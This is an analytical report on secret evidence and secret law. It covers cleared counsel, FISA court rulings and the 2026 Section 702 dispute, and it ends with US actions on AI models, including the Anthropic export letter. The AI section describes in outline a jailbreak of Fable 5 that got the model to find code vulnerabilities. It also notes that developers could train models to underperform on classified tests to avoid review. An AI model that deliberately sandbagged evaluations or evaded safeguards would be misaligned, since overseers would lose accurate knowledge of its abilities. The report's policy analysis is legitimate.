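After the US Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention, many of the prisoners' own lawyers obtained security clearances. A court order required these lawyers to read and store classified material at a secure site near Washington. They could keep visiting their clients but could not tell them any classified information that the clients had not provided. They also had to treat what a prisoner told them as classified until a government team separate from the opposing lawyers had reviewed it.

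These lawyers had a clear advantage over a British special advocate because they could still question their clients after reading the secret evidence. A lawyer who had read a report placing a client at a particular guesthouse, for example, could ask where the client had stayed that year and compare the answer with the file. But if the report was classified, the lawyer could not describe it, so the client might not think to mention a fact that disproved it.

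Trade cases use a similar arrangement for business secrets. When American manufacturers complain that foreign rivals are selling goods at unfairly low prices, the Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission collect both sides' costs, prices and customer lists. The agencies release this information under a protective order to the opposing lawyers and the experts working with them, but not to their clients. A lawyer who breaks the order can lose the right to practice before the agency for up to seven years. The companies must also file public versions of their submissions that summarize the confidential parts.

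A trade lawyer's client can often give a useful answer without seeing the secret evidence, because it knows its own prices and the market. The penalties also strongly deter leaks, because specialist lawyers need continued access to earn a living.

British judges have rejected similar arrangements for national security evidence. Ouseley objected that the lawyers would have to keep secrets from their own clients, who might press them for information, and that even silence in answer to a question could reveal something. He also argued that the client still could not give instructions about the secret evidence. Some lawyers might also fail the vetting, which would be embarrassing, and those who passed might face conflicts in later cases.

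The American examples suggest that these problems are manageable in some settings. But the government controlled the Guantanamo prisoners' communications, so a careless remark by a lawyer was less dangerous than it would be with a client who was free. In trade cases, a leak could cost a company a lot of money but would not usually expose an informant. The examples weaken the assumption that a party's own lawyers can never see secret evidence, though they do not show that cleared counsel would be safe in every espionage case.

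### Chin's proposal for the surveillance court

Simon Chin's proposal for a permanent advocate, in his 2021 study of the surveillance court, starts from the bill that Congress rejected. Under that bill, the advocate would have needed a judge's permission to join a case. Chin thought judges had used their discretion over amici too narrowly, so his advocate could join without permission after certifying that the case fell into a category set by Congress. The categories would include:

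- new or significant questions of law
- new surveillance programs and technologies
- yearly reviews of whole programs
- cases about political or religious activity, or about politicians and other sensitive subjects

The advocate would receive every final application and have a permanent staff. Over time, the advocate and staff would learn the court's past rulings and could notice when the government's position had changed. Lack of that knowledge hampered the amicus in the 2015 review of FBI searches.

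Chin also proposed that the advocate audit a random sample of approved applications and report the results to the court. The main purpose would be to make agents careful, since any application might be chosen, rather than to catch particular mistakes. He did not specify a sample size, but auditing one application in 1,000 would probably change nothing, and auditing one in two or three would overwhelm the office. Justice Department reviewers had examined 95 applications between May 2020 and March 2021, and the work was labor-intensive. Chin suggested concentrating on applications to monitor Americans and on other sensitive cases.

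John Bates, the former presiding judge who opposed the original bill, had warned that the government would have to submit drafts much earlier than seven days in advance, causing delay, and that an advocate could contribute little in an emergency. Chin replied that few cases would qualify. The government sought orders against only about 102 American targets in 2020. The court could set deadlines, and in emergencies it could rule first and hear the advocate afterward. This answers the objection well for hearings, but someone would still have to read hundreds of applications to decide which to contest. The office could do much of that while the court's staff reviewed the drafts.

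Bates also warned that officials would tell the court less. Chin answered that most hearings would still be one-sided, and that the errors in the Carter Page applications cast doubt on how candid the government already was. Chin added that a judge who suspected officials were holding back could demand more information, but this last point is weak because a judge may not know that anything is missing. The audits could partly address this problem by giving officials a reason to be complete even in cases the advocate did not join. They would work only if the FBI opened its underlying files to the auditors, and the bureau would probably resist that more strongly than it would resist facing an opponent at a hearing.

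The constitutional objection to a public advocate was that the advocate might lack the personal stake needed to appeal. Chin considered this the only constitutional question still open and thought Congress could work around it. If courts refused to let the advocate appeal, the advocate could still argue before the surveillance court, and Congress could then require that court to send disputed questions of law to the Court of Review.

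Chin accepted that his plan was not the most politically realistic option, since Congress had failed to pass even modest changes to the amicus panel in 2020.

### When the advocate cannot ask the client

An advocate who has read the secret file usually cannot ask the client whether it is true. Suppose the file contains an informant's report that an engineer met a foreign official in March to hand over documents. A special advocate can ask how the informant knew, look for contradictions and suggest that the meeting was about a sale. But if the engineer was abroad that week, the advocate cannot prove it without knowing about the trip. The special advocates in AF (No 3) described their position in much the same way, saying that they could test the government's evidence but could not supply an explanation that only the client knew.

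British practice offers several partial remedies:

- The advocate can question the client before reading the file, but does not yet know what to ask.
- If there are two advocates, one can read the file while the other keeps talking to the client. They cannot discuss the secret material with each other, so the second advocate has the same problem.
- The client can send the advocate information at any time, but has to guess what is relevant.
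- The advocate can ask the judge to approve a question to the client. The government sees the proposed question first and can object, and the wording may reveal the advocate's line of argument. For messages that are not sensitive, a separate government team can check them without showing them to the lawyers on the case.

Canada once allowed more contact. Lawyers for the Security Intelligence Review Committee, an independent body that used to hear some of its immigration cases, could keep questioning the person after reading the secret file, but they had to ask indirectly to avoid revealing what they knew. A clever suspect might still work out the secret from the questions, but Canada's practice shows that a complete ban on contact is a choice about how much risk to accept.

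The ban matters most when the case depends on something only the client knows, and less when the answer is in the government's own files. An advocate with access to the FBI's records could have found several of the facts missing from the first Page application without speaking to Page.

It may hardly matter when the dispute is about whether officials followed the law. After a leak of data about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, the government secretly set up a relocation program and excluded two of the people affected, a judge and a journalist, without their knowledge. The Administrative Court Blog's *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment* (2025) reports that special advocates challenged the decision for them in closed hearings and won.

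A special advocate's job is especially hard in the surveillance court because the target must not know that the case exists. The government cannot reveal even the gist while the surveillance continues, and the advocate cannot question the target beforehand. LetterOne, by contrast, knew that the government had ordered it to sell Upp and could tell its advocate about its business before the advocate read the secret file.

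## Secret rulings and the duty to publish them

The government has a reason to hide how a judge ruled on a particular person's surveillance, because disclosure would warn that person. The same reason does not justify hiding the judge's interpretation of a statute, which affects everyone the statute covers. A binding interpretation of a public statute is secret law if the public cannot read the interpretation.

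The telephone-records program relied on secret law for seven years. Anyone could read the statute, but the public did not know how broadly judges had interpreted the word "relevant," so voters could not ask Congress to change that interpretation.

The court issued other secret rulings. *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the court's interpretations as a "secret body of common law," meaning rules that judges build up case by case. It reports that when the ACLU asked the court to release records, Judge John Bates acknowledged several "legally significant decisions that remain classified."

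### How much of a ruling the government can publish

A judge's explanation of what a statute permits can often be understood without secret facts such as the name of a target, the company that helps with the surveillance or the method of interception. The court's 2025 ruling on Section 702 is a useful example, because part of it concerned software the FBI used on classified data.

The independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) described the software in a 2026 report. After searching for a foreign target's messages, an FBI analyst could use a "participants filter" to pick one of the target's correspondents from a drop-down menu and read only the messages involving that person. If the correspondent was an American engineer, using the filter was much like searching for the engineer by name. The FBI's rules require approval, a written justification and a record for a search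 about an American. But the bureau had treated the filter as a way to sort results, so the software required neither approval nor a justification and did not record each use.

The FBI had used the filter since 2014. Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem in August 2024, decided in February 2025 that using the filter amounted to a new search, and told the FBI to switch it off. The FBI later changed the software to treat each use as a search, and turned the filter back on.

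The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court discussed the filter in its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released with redactions in September 2025 (ODNI, 2025). The published text explains how the filter worked, why the department considered its use a search, and what the FBI promised to do before reactivating it. The government was therefore able to disclose a legal problem with a classified system while keeping other details secret.

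Law and fact are harder to separate in some cases. If the question is whether a statute covers a new interception technique, the judge's reasons may have to describe the technique. Publishing that description could help a foreign government avoid surveillance, but nobody may be able to follow the argument without it. The government then has a good case for publishing a summary instead of the opinion, though it can usually still tell the public how the judge interpreted the statute.

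### The duty to declassify

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 made publication a legal duty. It requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to consult the Attorney General and review every ruling by the surveillance court or the Court of Review that contains a "significant construction or interpretation" of the law. The director must then make the ruling public "to the greatest extent practicable," but may redact it.

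The director can waive this duty in order to protect national security or intelligence sources and methods, but must then publish an unclassified statement in which the Attorney General summarizes the significant interpretation of the law. The statement must make clear that it is not part of the court's opinion.

The 2015 act set no deadline. In 2024 Congress required the director to finish each review as soon as practicable, and within 180 days of starting it, but the law does not say when the review must start.

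The duty also covers only rulings by the two courts, so government lawyers can still interpret a statute in secret. In *FISA* (2026), a Senate speech on April 16, Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affected Americans' privacy. He said the director had refused to declassify it. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reported that some coverage had wrongly linked this warning to the court's March 17 ruling, when it concerned a different classified opinion. If executive branch lawyers wrote that opinion, the law does not require anyone to publish it.

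### The ruling of March 17, 2026

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance but objected to the tools agencies used to filter search results. The opinion is still classified, so the public knows about it only from press reports, lawmakers and unclassified talking points the administration sent to Congress.

*The New York Times* reported the details on April 9. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the newspaper said agencies would have to re-engineer the filters. The judge had found that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those involving an American made it a search about the American, which is subject to stricter rules. The Justice Department had reached a similar conclusion about the FBI's participants filter a year earlier.

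The talking points were milder, stating that the agencies' proposed approach "could present deficiencies." According to them, the government had until April 16 to fix the problems or appeal. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had chosen to appeal. Wyden objected that Congress could not know what reforms the law needed while an appeal was pending.

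None of these accounts describes the filters as artificial intelligence, and the FBI's original filter was a menu with a search bar. In the April speech, Wyden separately raised a concern about whether agencies could use commercial AI products to analyze bulk data on Americans.

The filters matter because the Justice Department's reviewers cannot check a search that leaves no record. Since 2024, the department has had to review, within 180 days, every search that the FBI identifies as being about an American. Its reviewers work from the electronic records that the FBI's systems create when an analyst runs a search. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, said that the FBI had used a second, similar filter after the department shut down the first, and that the National Security Agency and the CIA had comparable tools. It argued that official figures showing better compliance could not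 be taken at face value.

PCLOB was less concerned about the FBI's original filter. The board thought the risk to privacy had probably been minimal, because the messages the filter displayed were nearly always ones the analyst's first search had already found. The Justice Department found no evidence that agents had used the filter for improper searches about Americans, although the missing records made misuse hard to rule out.

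The board's assessment does not show how serious the problems described in the 2026 ruling were. The later filters may have worked differently, and the judge may have found actual misuse or only missing safeguards. Wyden, who has access to classified information, told colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses," while the administration's talking points mentioned possible deficiencies. People who cannot read the opinion have no good way to tell which description is accurate.

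### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, but Congress passed short extensions while it argued over a longer renewal. On April 30, Wyden told the Senate that the public needed to know about the ruling. The Intercept (2026) reported that Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, responded by warning of "consequences" for "distorting highly classified material."

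Cotton still wanted the government to publish the ruling. He and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General that they expected its release within 15 days, in time to inform the Senate's debate. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces the letter, which asked for publication "consistent with the protection of sources and methods."

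The administration did not release the opinion by May 15, the date the senators had requested. Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues on June 3 that the administration had refused, and he left a classified description of the court's findings in a secure room where senators and their cleared staff could read it.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12. Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt blamed President Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill that he could not get through Congress. The dispute over the secret ruling may also have made agreement harder.

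The surveillance continued after the statute lapsed. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) explains that the court's existing approvals remain in force after a lapse, in this case until March 2027. In a later statement, EPIC called the court's order the only legal document keeping the program alive. The lapse therefore made the unpublished ruling more important, because the ruling contained both the program's current authorization and the court's objections to how agencies had been running it.

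The arrangement also depends on companies' cooperation. Before an earlier deadline in 2024, two service providers privately warned the government they would stop complying if Congress let the law lapse, despite the court's approval of the program that year.

### The missed deadline and EPIC's lawsuit

The deadline was September 13, 2026, 180 days after the ruling. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the date had passed without publication and that the responsibility lay with Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence.

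In October, Wyden and fellow Democratic senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They asked Clayton and Attorney General Todd Blanche to explain the delay and name the officials responsible for it by November 6, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026).

The administration had a possible defense in September, because the statutory deadline runs from the start of the review. If officials had waited a month to begin, they had another month to finish. But in its public documentation, the government had promised a review "within 180 days of issuance," and it had released the 2025 opinion 178 days after the court issued it. The defense was weaker by late October, because Cotton and Warner had written at the end of April that the review was already under way. If they were right, even the later deadline expired by October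 28.

EPIC had meanwhile requested the opinion on October 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the director's office agreed on October 15 to handle the request quickly, then did not answer EPIC's emails of October 30 and November 16. EPIC sued on November 24 in the federal trial court in Washington. When Rijo wrote on November 28, the opinion was still secret and Congress had not renewed Section 702.

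The administration does not appear to have publicly explained the delay. It may have wanted to wait for the appeal, or the newer filters may reveal more about intelligence methods than the FBI's menu did. Either could justify redactions or a waiver. But a waiver requires a public summary of the court's interpretation, and the senators' demand for an explanation suggests the government had not published that summary.

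### What members of Congress can see

Congress receives the court's significant opinions, and the Justice Department delivered the March ruling to it in April. The 2024 act entitled the party leaders of both houses, and the senior Republican and Democrat on each house's intelligence and judiciary committees, to attend "any proceeding" of the two FISA courts or to send staff.

The Justice Department wrote the rules for these visits, even though it is usually the only party in the courtroom. In a letter to the Attorney General, Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed their objections:

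- Observers could not take notes.
- They could discuss what they had heard only with other lawmakers and staff designated to attend.
- The department could remove them from parts of a hearing.
- It said it might have room for only four of them at a time.
- Lawmakers could not attend the same hearing as their own designated staff.

The senators argued that Congress had granted access to every proceeding, and that secrecy could not justify removing people who were allowed to see classified material. The statute's wording supports the senators. The department's caution about note-taking is easier to understand than a rule that separates lawmakers from their expert staff.

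Even if lawmakers could attend the surveillance court without restriction, they might not learn much. In The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency*, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, pointed out that they would not see how exchanges over the draft had already shaped an application. An anonymous former official worried about leaks. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thought that few busy lawmakers would attend and that those who did might misremember the proceedings.

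Goitein saw more value in the 2024 act's requirement for transcripts of the court's proceedings. According to a summary by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, the government must tell Congress when a transcript exists and make it available within three business days of a request. Transcripts let more people in Congress check what the government told a judge. But lawmakers who read a transcript or a classified ruling still cannot tell voters what it contains, which is why Wyden could only urge colleagues to visit a secure room.

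### Who can enforce the duty

The executive branch controls almost every step of publication. The director starts the review and decides what to redact and whether to waive the duty. The director must consult the Attorney General, whose department may have just lost the argument described in the opinion. The provision sets no penalty for missing the deadline and gives judges no role in enforcing it. An official who ignores the duty can therefore avoid publishing even the summary that a waiver requires.

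Lawsuits like EPIC's offer a partial remedy. A judge can order an agency to respond to a request, set a timetable and make the agency give reasons for withholding records. But the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, and judges usually defer to agencies about the harm that releasing records would cause.

A similar case suggests what EPIC might expect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued the FBI for records of Section 702 violations. Cato (2026) reported that the FBI finished reviewing the material within five days of a March order by Judge James Boasberg, then held it for over two more weeks and withheld 14 pages completely. The lawsuit produced some records but left most decisions about secrecy to the FBI. EPIC may be in a stronger position because a separate statute already requires the government to publish significant rulings.

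Congress can also use the need to renew Section 702 as leverage. The lapse put little immediate pressure on the administration because the surveillance could continue, but the government will need a new law to obtain another yearly approval after March 2027. Lawmakers could refuse to pass that law until the ruling is published. This would help with this ruling, but not with one issued just after a renewal.

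A more lasting solution would give a judge some control over publication. Congress could require the surveillance court to prepare a public account of its legal reasoning, as British judges do after closed hearings, and let the government object to particular passages. Officials could reasonably reply that they know better than a judge which harmless-looking details would help a foreign intelligence service. But a judge who accepted every redaction could still make the government publish the rest on time.

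## Government decisions about AI that rest on confidential information

In June 2026, the US government made two important decisions about AI using information it did not publish. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to set up classified tests for powerful AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to take two models off the market, in a letter that did not specify the danger. The department reversed that decision before any judge ruled on it.

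### Why AI information is secret, and who lacks it

The government might classify intelligence about foreign hackers' attempts to misuse a model. Companies usually treat their training methods as trade secrets. The exact instructions that bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers, no matter who discovered them.

The same fact can be secret for several reasons. Suppose a company finds a way to trick a rival's model into writing malicious software. Publishing the trick would help attackers, the company may regard its testing method as a trade secret, and the government may classify its own estimate of the damage.

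A suitable remedy depends on the reason for secrecy and on who lacks the information:

| Who lacks it | Classified | Trade secret | Useful to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Publish the legal standard, the outcome and a summary | Publish the document without the secret passages | Publish the details after a fix |
| The company affected | Brief its cleared staff or lawyers, and tell the company the gist | Show a rival's secrets to its outside lawyers only | Tell its security staff immediately |
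| Rival companies | Publish the standard that will apply to them | Withhold it | Privately warn those with the same weakness |
| Congress | Brief members and cleared staff in private | Send a confidential report | Brief members without giving the working method |
| The courts | Let the judge read it in private, with a cleared lawyer to oppose the government | Seal the documents and let both sides' lawyers read them | Seal the documents and appoint a technical expert |

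Unlike the target of a surveillance order, an AI developer has to know about an order to withdraw its model, because it has to carry the order out. It also usually understands the model better than the government does. Keeping a weakness secret from the public protects people until it is fixed, but the developer has to know about the weakness to fix it.

Classified intelligence is harder to share. If the government learned of a weakness from an informant in a foreign hacking group, telling the developer how it knew could endanger the informant. Officials could often still describe the weakness without mentioning the source.

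### Executive Order 14409

The June 2 order concerns models that are good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. Such models can help defenders repair their networks or help attackers break in. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the order's central instruction, under which agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) were to develop "a classified benchmarking process," meaning secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The tests would also determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."

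A participating developer talks to the government during a model's development to find out whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer gives agencies access for up to 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agencies get this access before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," which can be well before a public launch. The agencies must protect the developer's intellectual property and keep what they learn confidential.

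Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless saw the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

The agencies had about two months to work out the details. On August 5, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that the White House intended to keep the resulting framework secret. De Mooy wrote that the process had so far run informally, without published criteria. Roughly 100 organizations had early access to restricted models, but the government had not explained how it chose those organizations. It had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal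 office that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. A foreign government could also learn from the questions which kinds of attack worry American agencies most. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some of its technical detail should stay secret.

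These reasons are weaker for the rules around the tests. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published the encryption key length at which a product becomes subject to export controls, while keeping its methods of assessing products classified. An AI equivalent would be harder to write. The amount of computing power used to train a model is easy to publish and measure, but developers can make a model much more capable afterward with little extra computing. A threshold based on hacking ability would match the danger more closely, though a precise one might reveal the test. The government could still name the types of ability that lead to review, say who decides, and explain what happens if the 30 days run out.

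The published order includes no way to contest a finding. De Mooy wants developers to receive the decision and a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and to be able to appeal to a different part of the government. A lawsuit would be difficult because courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences. If a company may lawfully ignore a finding that its model is covered, the government can argue that courts cannot review the finding.

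De Mooy suspects that companies cooperated with the government because resisting would have hurt them more. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. By then Anthropic had already faced consequences after turning down an informal request.

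### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. It had also released Mythos 5, which the government treated as a similar risk. An administration official told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models and that the company had not done so. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's failure to pause the release led to the letter.

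The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. According to a customer's later complaint, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

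Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, lost access too.

Export officials call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to notify a company privately that it needs a license, effective immediately, for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department does not publish them. Secrecy and speed make sense when a shipment is about to leave for a military buyer. In this case, the department applied the same method to every foreign user of a product already on the market, which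 Just Security called unprecedented.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic had also seen a demonstration and a report it believed was the basis for the order, but it had to guess which evidence the government had relied on and whether there was more.

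### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defense of the order. In his account, as summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

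The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's products went offline, which makes the report more credible in one respect. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so Anthropic would have had a legitimate interest in knowing exactly what Amazon had told the government.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The technique had turned up a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

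The government can make its case without showing that the demonstration itself did any harm. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use that finding to break in. Minor results from a short test may also understate what a skilled attacker could do with more time. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down only until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Even a short delay can help if it lets defenders repair important systems first.

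Still, these arguments apply to any model with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict the others. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The government needed evidence that Fable was more dangerous than competing models, or a reason to start with Anthropic.

Much of this dispute was testable. Independent experts could have privately tried the same technique on Fable and several other models and compared the flaws each model found. This would have shown whether Fable gave attackers something new, and it would not have required exposing an intelligence source or publishing the jailbreak. It would not have settled how much risk to accept or accounted for any classified evidence of real attacks. But it would have narrowed the disagreement, and it might have cleared up a discrepancy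 in the government's account, in which Sacks described a jailbreak of Fable and the official cited by Axios described one of Mythos.

A written explanation could also have helped the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This encouraged suspicion that officials were punishing the company. Good evidence about the jailbreak would have been the best way to answer that suspicion.

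### Congress's questions and the end of the shutdown

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the agencies and outside experts who had prepared them. They also wanted to know:

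- whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard
- whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem
- what the department would require before it lifted the order, and who would decide

The members asked for answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. They were therefore asking the government to share its evidence with people entitled to see it, not to publish it.

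On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the two sides had made "significant progress." The company no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had assessed "diversion risks," the export control term for the danger that a product will reach someone who should not have it. Lutnick had concluded that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, but the letter did not elaborate.

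The government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Negotiation probably ended the shutdown faster than a contested lawsuit would have. But outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a dangerous weakness, the government had decided the danger was small, or the company had made unrelated concessions to get its products back.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis of the order became clearer on June 16, when Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation about goods for military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that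 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as the section requires.

A larger problem is that export law covers the transfer of technology, and a person who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers. The model weights, the numbers that make the model work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the Commerce Department has previously said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

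The department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a finished program's source code, which is possible but laborious. The deemed export rule does not cover finished programs, even though someone might reconstruct the source code from them.

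Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. This would justify restricting dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. So the legal argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

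Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework, while the Harvard essay called its backing "novel and uncertain." Discussing the law in detail, as both did, required knowing what the department was claiming but not how the jailbreak worked. Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which law the department was using.

### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

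Legion LegalTech, a small American company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case management software for lawyers that is built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, Legion sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because the company could not recover ground lost to competitors.

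According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law used mainly for sanctions. The sanctions law protects the free exchange of "informational materials," and Legion contended that the models qualified.

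Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. When reporters asked about it, the company referred them to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. A company that needs a license has an obvious reason to avoid suing the officials who issue it. A customer has less to lose by suing but knows much less about the evidence. Legion could describe the damage to its business and argue about the law, but it had no inside knowledge of the jailbreak.

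Legion dropped the case after the government restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case had always been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." Shutzer was speaking as an advocate, and the government did have some evidence, but it never had to show that evidence to a judge. No court decided whether using a model counts as an export.

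### What a court can review now

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a federal agency's final decision can usually ask a court to review it. The agency gives the court the administrative record, the file on which it based the decision, and the judge asks whether the decision was reasonable and lawful. The US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record as "slim."

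In Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public rulemaking and judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have used the ordinary procedure to argue that the Commerce Department's evidence was too weak, and the department did not have to assemble a record for a judge. The usual justification is that export decisions involve foreign policy and secret intelligence, and that lawsuits could delay urgent decisions.

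A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, for example by punishing the company for its speech or taking away its business without fair procedure. It can also argue that the department acted ultra vires, meaning outside the powers Congress gave it.

Ultra vires claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company challenged its placement on a Commerce Department trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the listing. Legion's argument that using a model is not an export would probably have faced the same test. A judge who doubted the government's reading might still have ruled for it because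 the error was not plain enough.

The choice of statute therefore matters a great deal. Courts review sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act under the ordinary standard, and the Act expressly lets the government show classified evidence to the judge ex parte and in camera. The Harvard essay describes the Act as an even weaker basis for restricting Fable than export law. But the Act's procedure shows that Congress can protect secret evidence while still letting a judge consider it.

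Anthropic also had options within the Commerce Department. It could apply for a license, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had explained how to do so. Export regulations let companies appeal many decisions to the Under Secretary who runs the export control bureau, but Lutnick outranks that official, so an appeal against Lutnick's letter would not have been very independent. Unlike surveillance of a suspected spy, the order against Anthropic did not need a judge's approval before or after it took effect.

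### What the pending bills would change

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the June 18 letter to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security oversee the largest developers. Its July text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains detailed rules about confidential information.

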